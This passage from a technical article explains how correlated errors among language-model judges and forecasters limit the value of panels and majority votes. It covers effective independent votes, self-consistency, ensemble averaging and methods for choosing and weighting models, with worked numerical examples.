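| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

To make the predictions, Kohli sorted the items in each dataset into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake in each group. Kohli then simulated panels whose judges voted independently at those error rates. The real panels were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated ones.

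Most of the effective votes came from the first few judges. On MNLI, panels of five averaged 1.96 effective votes, compared with 2.18 for all nine judges and a ceiling of 2.56. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature hardly changed the result. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated and the panel gave 1.94 effective votes.

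On MNLI, errors were only slightly more correlated within model families (0.44 on average) than across them (0.39). The most correlated pairs were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Each pair spans two families, but the models in the first two pairs are all closed and those in the third are both open-weight. This is only weak evidence that models cluster by release type, because 16 of the 36 possible pairs match in release type and the top three would all match by chance about 8% of the time.

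### What unanimous verdicts were worth

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct for 90.9% of them. Kohli estimates that it would have been correct for about 99.98% if the judges were independent. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority label was correct 63.1% of the time.

A unanimous verdict still had odds of 10 to 1 of being correct, compared with about 2 to 1 for the average judge, whose accuracy was about 67.5%. If two independent judges had that accuracy and split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels, a verdict they agreed on would have odds of about 8.6 to 1. Unanimity among the nine real judges was therefore slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

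### People as a comparison

Using the same formula, Kohli estimates that simulated panels of ten human raters are equivalent to 5.79 independent votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Each panel's labels were drawn at random, ten per item, from the 100 that people had given. The simulated raters are therefore independent on every item, but the estimates fall below ten because the formula treats raters as dependent when they find the same items difficult.

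That makes them a better comparison than nine perfectly independent votes. Nine such raters would be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 independent votes, or 1.6 to 2.5 times as many as the nine models. Some of the difference may come from noise, since people's careless mistakes lower the correlation between their errors. The same 100 labels also determine which answers count as correct. The comparison suggests that the ambiguity of the items doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors, but it doesn't measure precisely how much is left unexplained.

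### How much of the shortfall is difficulty

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the accuracy gap on MNLI to difficulty when using three difficulty groups, and 13.5% when using ten. But these groups are based on how much people disagreed, and an item that is clear to people can be hard for models.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 70% of items are trivial for every model and 30% are impossible, and that human disagreement doesn't reveal which are which. Nine models would all be right on the same 70%, so a majority vote would also be 70% accurate. A simulation that treated all items as equally hard would predict 90% accuracy for the majority, and the 20-point gap would look like dependence between the models.

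On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still counted as only 2.67 independent votes. They therefore share errors even on items that people find clear. This could be because they share a misconception or because these items are difficult for models in particular.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" label. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's answer. Kohli sampled equally from clear and ambiguous items, so the results may not carry over to a task with fewer ambiguous cases.

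### Choosing the best judge with hindsight

On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel. But Kohli used the same answer key to identify the best judge and to score it, and notes that identifying the best judge requires correct labels. A user without them would have to guess.

The best judge also changed between datasets, and the panel helped users who didn't know which judge to trust. Choosing Claude for its SNLI score would have given 68.3% accuracy on MNLI, where Qwen3-32B was best and the panel scored 72.0%. The panel also beat the average MNLI judge by about 4.5 points.

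*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar comparison. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Again, the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers.

### Thirty-two newer judges

Kohli's panel included some older models, such as GPT-4o. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the same three datasets, this panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes, slightly less than Kohli's nine judges. A different panel of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.68.

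The results for the three language datasets imply mean error correlations of about 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's study. The newer models may be more alike, or a larger share of their remaining errors may be on ambiguous items.

Li, Yu and Li also show that the effective size depends on what the panel is for. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a panel that unanimously chooses the most popular label gets the answer right but misses the disagreement. The 32 models together matched the human split as closely as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels would for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. A third measure, of how varied the models' departures from the human split were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel may therefore help a user who wants a range of plausible readings more than a user who wants a single correct answer.

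### Seven models with three prompts each

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 21 judges, made by running seven models with three prompts each, to check 12,726 product listings. Each judge decided whether a listing supported a stated fact (such as a laptop stand being silver), contradicted it or left it unclear.

Right/wrong errors correlated at 0.53 within families, 0.34 across families and 0.36 overall, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. But each "family" is a single model, so the 0.53 measures how much a model repeats its errors when the prompt changes, not how similar two different Claude or Qwen models are.

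With one prompt each, the seven models would be worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.34), or 2.3 votes. The other 14 configurations add less than a third of a vote. Three models with one prompt each were also more accurate on average than one model with three prompts (91.8% compared with 89.9%).

This panel was worth about the same number of independent votes as Kohli's panels but, unlike them, it beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. However, the reference labels favour the panel. The listings were artificial, and the process that generated them also labelled them. When the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of listings, the researchers accepted the label without having a person check each case, so a judge that correctly disagreed would be marked wrong.

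An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, all from split votes. From this audit, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy by about two points and could raise the best judge's by as much, so in the worst case the panel's lead would disappear.

The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels in the audit, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. That is well below the 9.1% for unanimous MNLI verdicts. The audited labels had further support because they also matched the label from the generating process. Whether a listing calls a laptop stand silver is also usually less open to interpretation than whether one sentence implies another. The reliability of a unanimous verdict therefore has to be measured on each task, even for panels with similar numbers of effective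 votes.

### Asking one model again

A user can also ask one model the same question many times and take its most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes how, as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of 80 yes/no questions and 30% of the time on each of another 20. A single answer is right 78% of the time on average. Unlimited samples would raise accuracy only to 80%, because the majority answer would be wrong on all 20 of the harder questions.

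Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, nine samples from the one model would count as 1.2 independent votes, while nine different models with errors as correlated as those of the six would count as 2.1.

Rerunning one model also adds little variety to open-ended answers, and using different models doesn't add much more. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), 16 models from ten families gave the equivalent of 1.69 distinct answers to cases with no single correct solution. Rerunning one model gave about 1.43, which is probably too high because the reruns also varied the order in which the case was presented.

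An accurate model tends to repeat its few errors when it answers the same questions again. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from an American law school admission test five times each. It got 97.4% right on the first try, and a majority vote over the five tries gave the same score. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of its first answers.

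Ding measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether its majority answer is right. The rank correlation was positive for every model and test but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science test, the majority answer from GPT-4.1, the frontier model, was wrong in 48% of its highly consistent sets, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. High self-agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with accuracy rising from 58% to 72%.

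A model from another developer offers a different kind of check, but it may have the same blind spot. In a small follow-up, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Missed by both | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

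The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The models had usually given these shared wrong answers consistently across their own samples, so a user could have been misled even when each model's answers were consistent and models from different developers agreed. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, though Ding cautions that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

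## Choosing and combining models whose errors differ

Suppose two models forecast the same event, one at 60% and the other at 80%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10, and the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.50, and the average forecast has a squared error of 0.49. In both cases, the average forecast's squared error is 0.01 lower than the mean of the two models' squared errors.

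Krogh and Vedelsby described this pattern for neural networks in 1994. It is known as the ambiguity decomposition:

squared error of the average = members' mean squared error − spread

The spread is the members' mean squared distance from their average. Both forecasts in the example are 10 percentage points from 70%, so the spread is 0.1², or 0.01. The equation holds exactly for every question and outcome. Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's error is never larger than the members' mean error. It can still be larger than the best member's error. When the event happened, the 80% forecast alone had an error of only 0.04.

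### When a different model is worth adding

Let E₁ and E₂ be two models' Brier scores over many questions, with the first model the better one, and let D be the mean squared gap between their forecasts. The spread of two forecasts is D/4, so their average beats the first model only if

E₂ − E₁ < D/2

Suppose the first model scores 0.200 and the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, which makes D 0.04.

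| Second model's Brier score | Score of the average | Compared with the first model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.210 | 0.195 | Better |
| 0.220 | 0.200 | Same |
| 0.240 | 0.210 | Worse |

Adding random noise with a variance of 0.04 to the first model's forecasts would produce the last row. The noisy copy differs from the original by the required amount and scores 0.240, but mixing it with the original makes the forecasts worse. A second model helps only if it differs in a way that corrects some of the first one's errors.

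### Five forecasts per question

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked how best to use five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Their models were three closed ones (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4), Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions.

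The researchers scored all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the models with at most three from any one model. Their scale runs from 0 points for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. The best combination had two forecasts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

For each member, they then compared this team with the best team that excluded it. Leaving out Grok made the team about 1.7 points worse, and leaving out the fine-tuned gpt-oss made it about 0.6 points worse. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini made it less than 0.1 points worse, because each could largely replace the other. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like those of the other frontier models.

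Release type and developer would both have predicted these differences poorly. Forecasts from Kimi, an open-weight model, were close to those of the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini, while those from Grok, also closed, were further away. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was also outside the group that included GPT-5, even though OpenAI developed both gpt-oss and GPT-5.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they picked the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so some of its lead is probably luck. On their scale, raising a correct forecast from 70% to 75% earns about 10 points. If two teams' scores typically differed by that much on each question, the difference in their averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Grok's 1.7 points would then be suggestive, and the 0.6 for gpt-oss could easily be due to chance.

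### Four forecasters with the same evidence

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found no clear gain over the best single model. They saved web search results for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open, then gave the same results to four models from different developers. These are the Brier scores for each model's last forecast on the 144 questions with known outcomes:

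| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Mean of the four forecasts | 0.219 |
| Median of the four forecasts | 0.215 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

The four models' scores average 0.225, so the spread of their forecasts improved the combined score by about 0.006. Including Claude, the weakest of the four, worsened it by roughly the same amount. Averaging still protects a user who doesn't know which model to trust. The models' order wasn't stable either, and Claude's score came close to the others' when the models used results from a different search service.

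The market price was more accurate than the models and quite different from their forecasts. An equal blend of the market price and the models' mean forecast scored 0.189. By the ambiguity decomposition, the two must have differed by about 18 percentage points on a typical question, which gives a D of about 0.034. The models' mean scored 0.043 worse than the market, which is more than half of D (0.017), so the blend improved on the models but not on the market. Giving the models a weight of only 20% brought the score to 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

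All four models also lacked the same information. Tao and colleagues used Gemini to diagnose the cases where the models trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. Averaging models that read the same pages can't supply a missing fact. The four models' scores differed by at most 0.027. Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, mostly because one service was poor. Giving each model a different source might therefore make their errors more varied, though the study didn't test such a panel.

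The two studies are compatible because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best weights with hindsight and could include a specially trained forecaster, while Tao and colleagues weighted four general-purpose models equally.

### Choosing models on a budget

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studies which models to choose for questions with fixed answers when a user can query only a few. It proves that if the models err independently, the best choice is the most accurate ones. A weaker independent model carries the same information as a stronger one with some answers flipped at random, so choosing the weaker model only adds noise. For example, a model that is wrong 40% of the time is equivalent to one that is wrong 20% of the time with a random third of its answers flipped.

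Correlated errors affect which models are best to combine. One method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. This reduction is called mutual information.

The researchers tested the method on 8,366 medical claims, which 12 models judged true or false. They used 80% of the claims to choose models and learn how to combine their answers, and the rest to measure the results.

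| Panel | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Most accurate model alone | 17.1% |
| Five most accurate models | 17.0% |
| Five models chosen by mutual information | 16.3% |
| Five models chosen for accuracy and low overlap | 17.3% |
| All twelve models | 18.8% |

The four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. In the run that the researchers describe, their method kept two of them, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it did not limit itself to one model per developer.

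The low-overlap method did worse because it counts shared correct answers, as well as shared errors, as repetition. The second model it selected was Llama 3.1 8B, which was 66% accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-5-chat. The low-overlap panel's error rate rose to 22.0% under a simple majority vote.

The gain from choosing well was small. The difference between 17.0% and 16.3% is about 12 claims out of the 1,673 in each test set. On general-knowledge questions, six models chosen by mutual information had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. A simple majority vote of the six most accurate had an error rate of 14.5%, so about half the difference came from how the answers were combined. On film reviews, where the models' errors were very strongly correlated, the choice of models hardly mattered.

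Using all twelve models was worse than using the best one alone, partly because the combining rule had to learn the best answer for each of 4,096 possible voting patterns from about 6,700 claims. But a weighted vote, which has far fewer numbers to learn, still had an error rate of 18.2%.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate the lowest error rate that an unlimited panel could reach if all its models were equally accurate and equally correlated:

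lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(error rate of one model) / √ρ)

Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, and it is higher than the correlation between the models' right/wrong marks. If each model is 80% accurate and ρ is 0.5, the marks correlate at about 0.3, and even a panel of unlimited size would be wrong on about 12% of questions.

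### Keeping weak judges

A user who wants a probability instead of a single answer may have reason to keep weaker models. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested this on four sets of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Many of the judges were reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. Li used half the items, with their correct labels, to learn how much weight to give each judge and to calibrate the panel's probabilities, so that verdicts given a 70% chance would be right about 70% of the time.

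After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four sets. On RewardBench 2, the panel's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7% for the correct answer, a difference few users would notice. Without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy.

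Weak judges can help because their disagreement can mark an item as uncertain and because a consistent bias can be reversed. On a yes/no question, an independent judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, if the user knows to reverse its verdicts. Li's method also estimates only one accuracy for each judge, so adding judges causes less trouble than it did for the combining rule that had to learn 4,096 patterns.

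### Discounting votes that come together

Li's weights depend on each judge's accuracy, but weighting by accuracy alone can give the wrong answer when judges share errors. Suppose judges A and B are each 80% accurate on yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.5. Judge C is 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of theirs. Yes and no are equally likely before the vote. A and B then vote yes, and C votes no.

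| | If A and B were independent | With their actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of yes after A and B vote | 16 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Odds of yes after C votes no | 16 to 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Probability of yes | 64% | 40% |

C's vote divides the odds by 9 in both columns. A user who treats A and B as independent will answer yes, although no is more likely.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build this kind of discount into the vote. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each pattern of votes a probability that depends on the true label:

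probability of the votes ∝ exp(sum of hⱼ × voteⱼ + sum over pairs of Wⱼₖ × voteⱼ × voteₖ)

A vote is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes. The coupling Wⱼₖ sets how much judges j and k tend to vote yes together, beyond what the true label explains. With a coupling of 0.4, a yes from one judge multiplies the odds that the other votes yes by about 1.5, if the true label and the remaining judges' votes stay the same.

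If the couplings are the same whether the true label is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which judges voted yes together. The method doesn't need an answer key. It alternates between estimating the true labels from the votes and re-estimating h and W from those estimated labels.

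In a three-judge example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, assuming that the judges are independent gives one label a probability of 97%, when the correct figure is 4%. The example is artificial, since the votes it uses would occur on only about one item in 400. On real tasks with ten judges, though, the researchers report large gains in accuracy.

| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
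|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Separate couplings require twice as many estimates, and they didn't help with summaries.

### Couplings within and across developers

The same study compares the average coupling between judges from one developer with the average between judges from different developers.

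| Pair of judges | Toxicity | Passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 0.296 | 0.375 | 0.111 |
| Both from Anthropic | 0.441 | 0.400 | 0.316 |
| Both from Meta | 0.488 | 0.397 | 0.152 |
| Both from DeepSeek | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.098 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that couplings are consistently higher within a family. Their figures support this in eight of nine comparisons, but on summaries the DeepSeek judges had a slightly lower coupling than judges from different developers. The panel had only two DeepSeek models, V3.2 and R1, so each DeepSeek figure describes a single pair. That pair had the strongest coupling in the table on toxicity and the weakest on summaries. Ruling out the pair because both models come from DeepSeek would therefore make sense for judging toxicity but not for judging summaries.

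These averages can't show whether release type matters. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues' list of judges, the three Claude models are closed and the other seven are open-weight. Of the 37 pairs from different developers, 21 combine a closed judge with an open-weight one and 16 are entirely open-weight. Averaging those two groups separately would be a useful test.

### Judges that resemble the models they grade

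When one model grades another, errors they share can distort the grade as well as make mistakes harder to catch. Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. They separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for the graded model's accuracy lowered it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, with the lowest value for Llama 3.3 70B. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%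 to 41%).

Shared mistakes can produce this effect even if a judge doesn't favor a familiar style. Suppose a judge is 90% accurate on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. It grades two models that are each 70% accurate.

| | Model that shares more errors with the judge | Model that shares fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 680 | 665 |
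| Right, but the judge is wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong, with the same answer as the judge | 60 | 45 |
| Answers the judge marks correct | 740 | 710 |

The judge overrates both models, but it gives the first a false lead of three percentage points. When Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model on HELM as a judge, the judges often overrated weaker models by more when those models came from their own developer. They also underrated models stronger than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

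Adding judges doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If every judge gives long answers one extra point, the average score for long answers will also be one point too high. *CARE*, a 2026 method for combining judges' scores, is designed to address this by treating influences such as answer length as a separate source of agreement.

### Measuring error correlation before choosing

A user can find models that complement each other by testing them on questions with known answers. Suppose model A is 85% accurate on a yes/no task. The user wants a second model to check it and will review every question on which the two disagree.

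| Second model | Accuracy | Error correlation with A | Answers that match A's | Matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 83% | 0.6 | 89% | 12% |
| C | 80% | 0.2 | 77% | 8% |

C is less accurate than B but catches more of A's mistakes. It also leaves the user with about twice as many questions to review, 23% instead of 11%. C is the better choice if a missed error is expensive, and B may be better if reviewing is. The following steps provide the numbers for this decision:

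1. Label a few hundred items from the task itself. With 300 items, an error correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, which is enough to distinguish 0.6 from 0.2 but not 0.40 from 0.35.
2. Run every candidate with the prompt, search tools and settings that it will have in real use. Run each one at least twice on some items to see how much its answers vary.
3. Calculate each model's accuracy, each pair's error correlation, and how often both models give the same wrong answer. For probability forecasts, compare the gap in Brier scores with half the mean squared gap between the forecasts.
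4. Start with the most accurate model and add another only if it improves the combined answer or catches enough errors to justify its cost. Test the final panel against the best single model on labelled items that played no part in the choice.
5. For a judge, compare its marks with the known answers separately for each model that it will grade.
6. Repeat the test when a developer updates a model or the task changes.

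A model's developer and release type can help a user decide which models to test, but they can't replace testing. Sun and colleagues found that computer-task judges from different families agreed about as much as judges from the same family, and Kimi's forecasts were close to those of closed models from two other companies. A user without labelled items should treat agreement between any two models as weaker evidence than two independent opinions, even if one model is open-weight and the other is closed.
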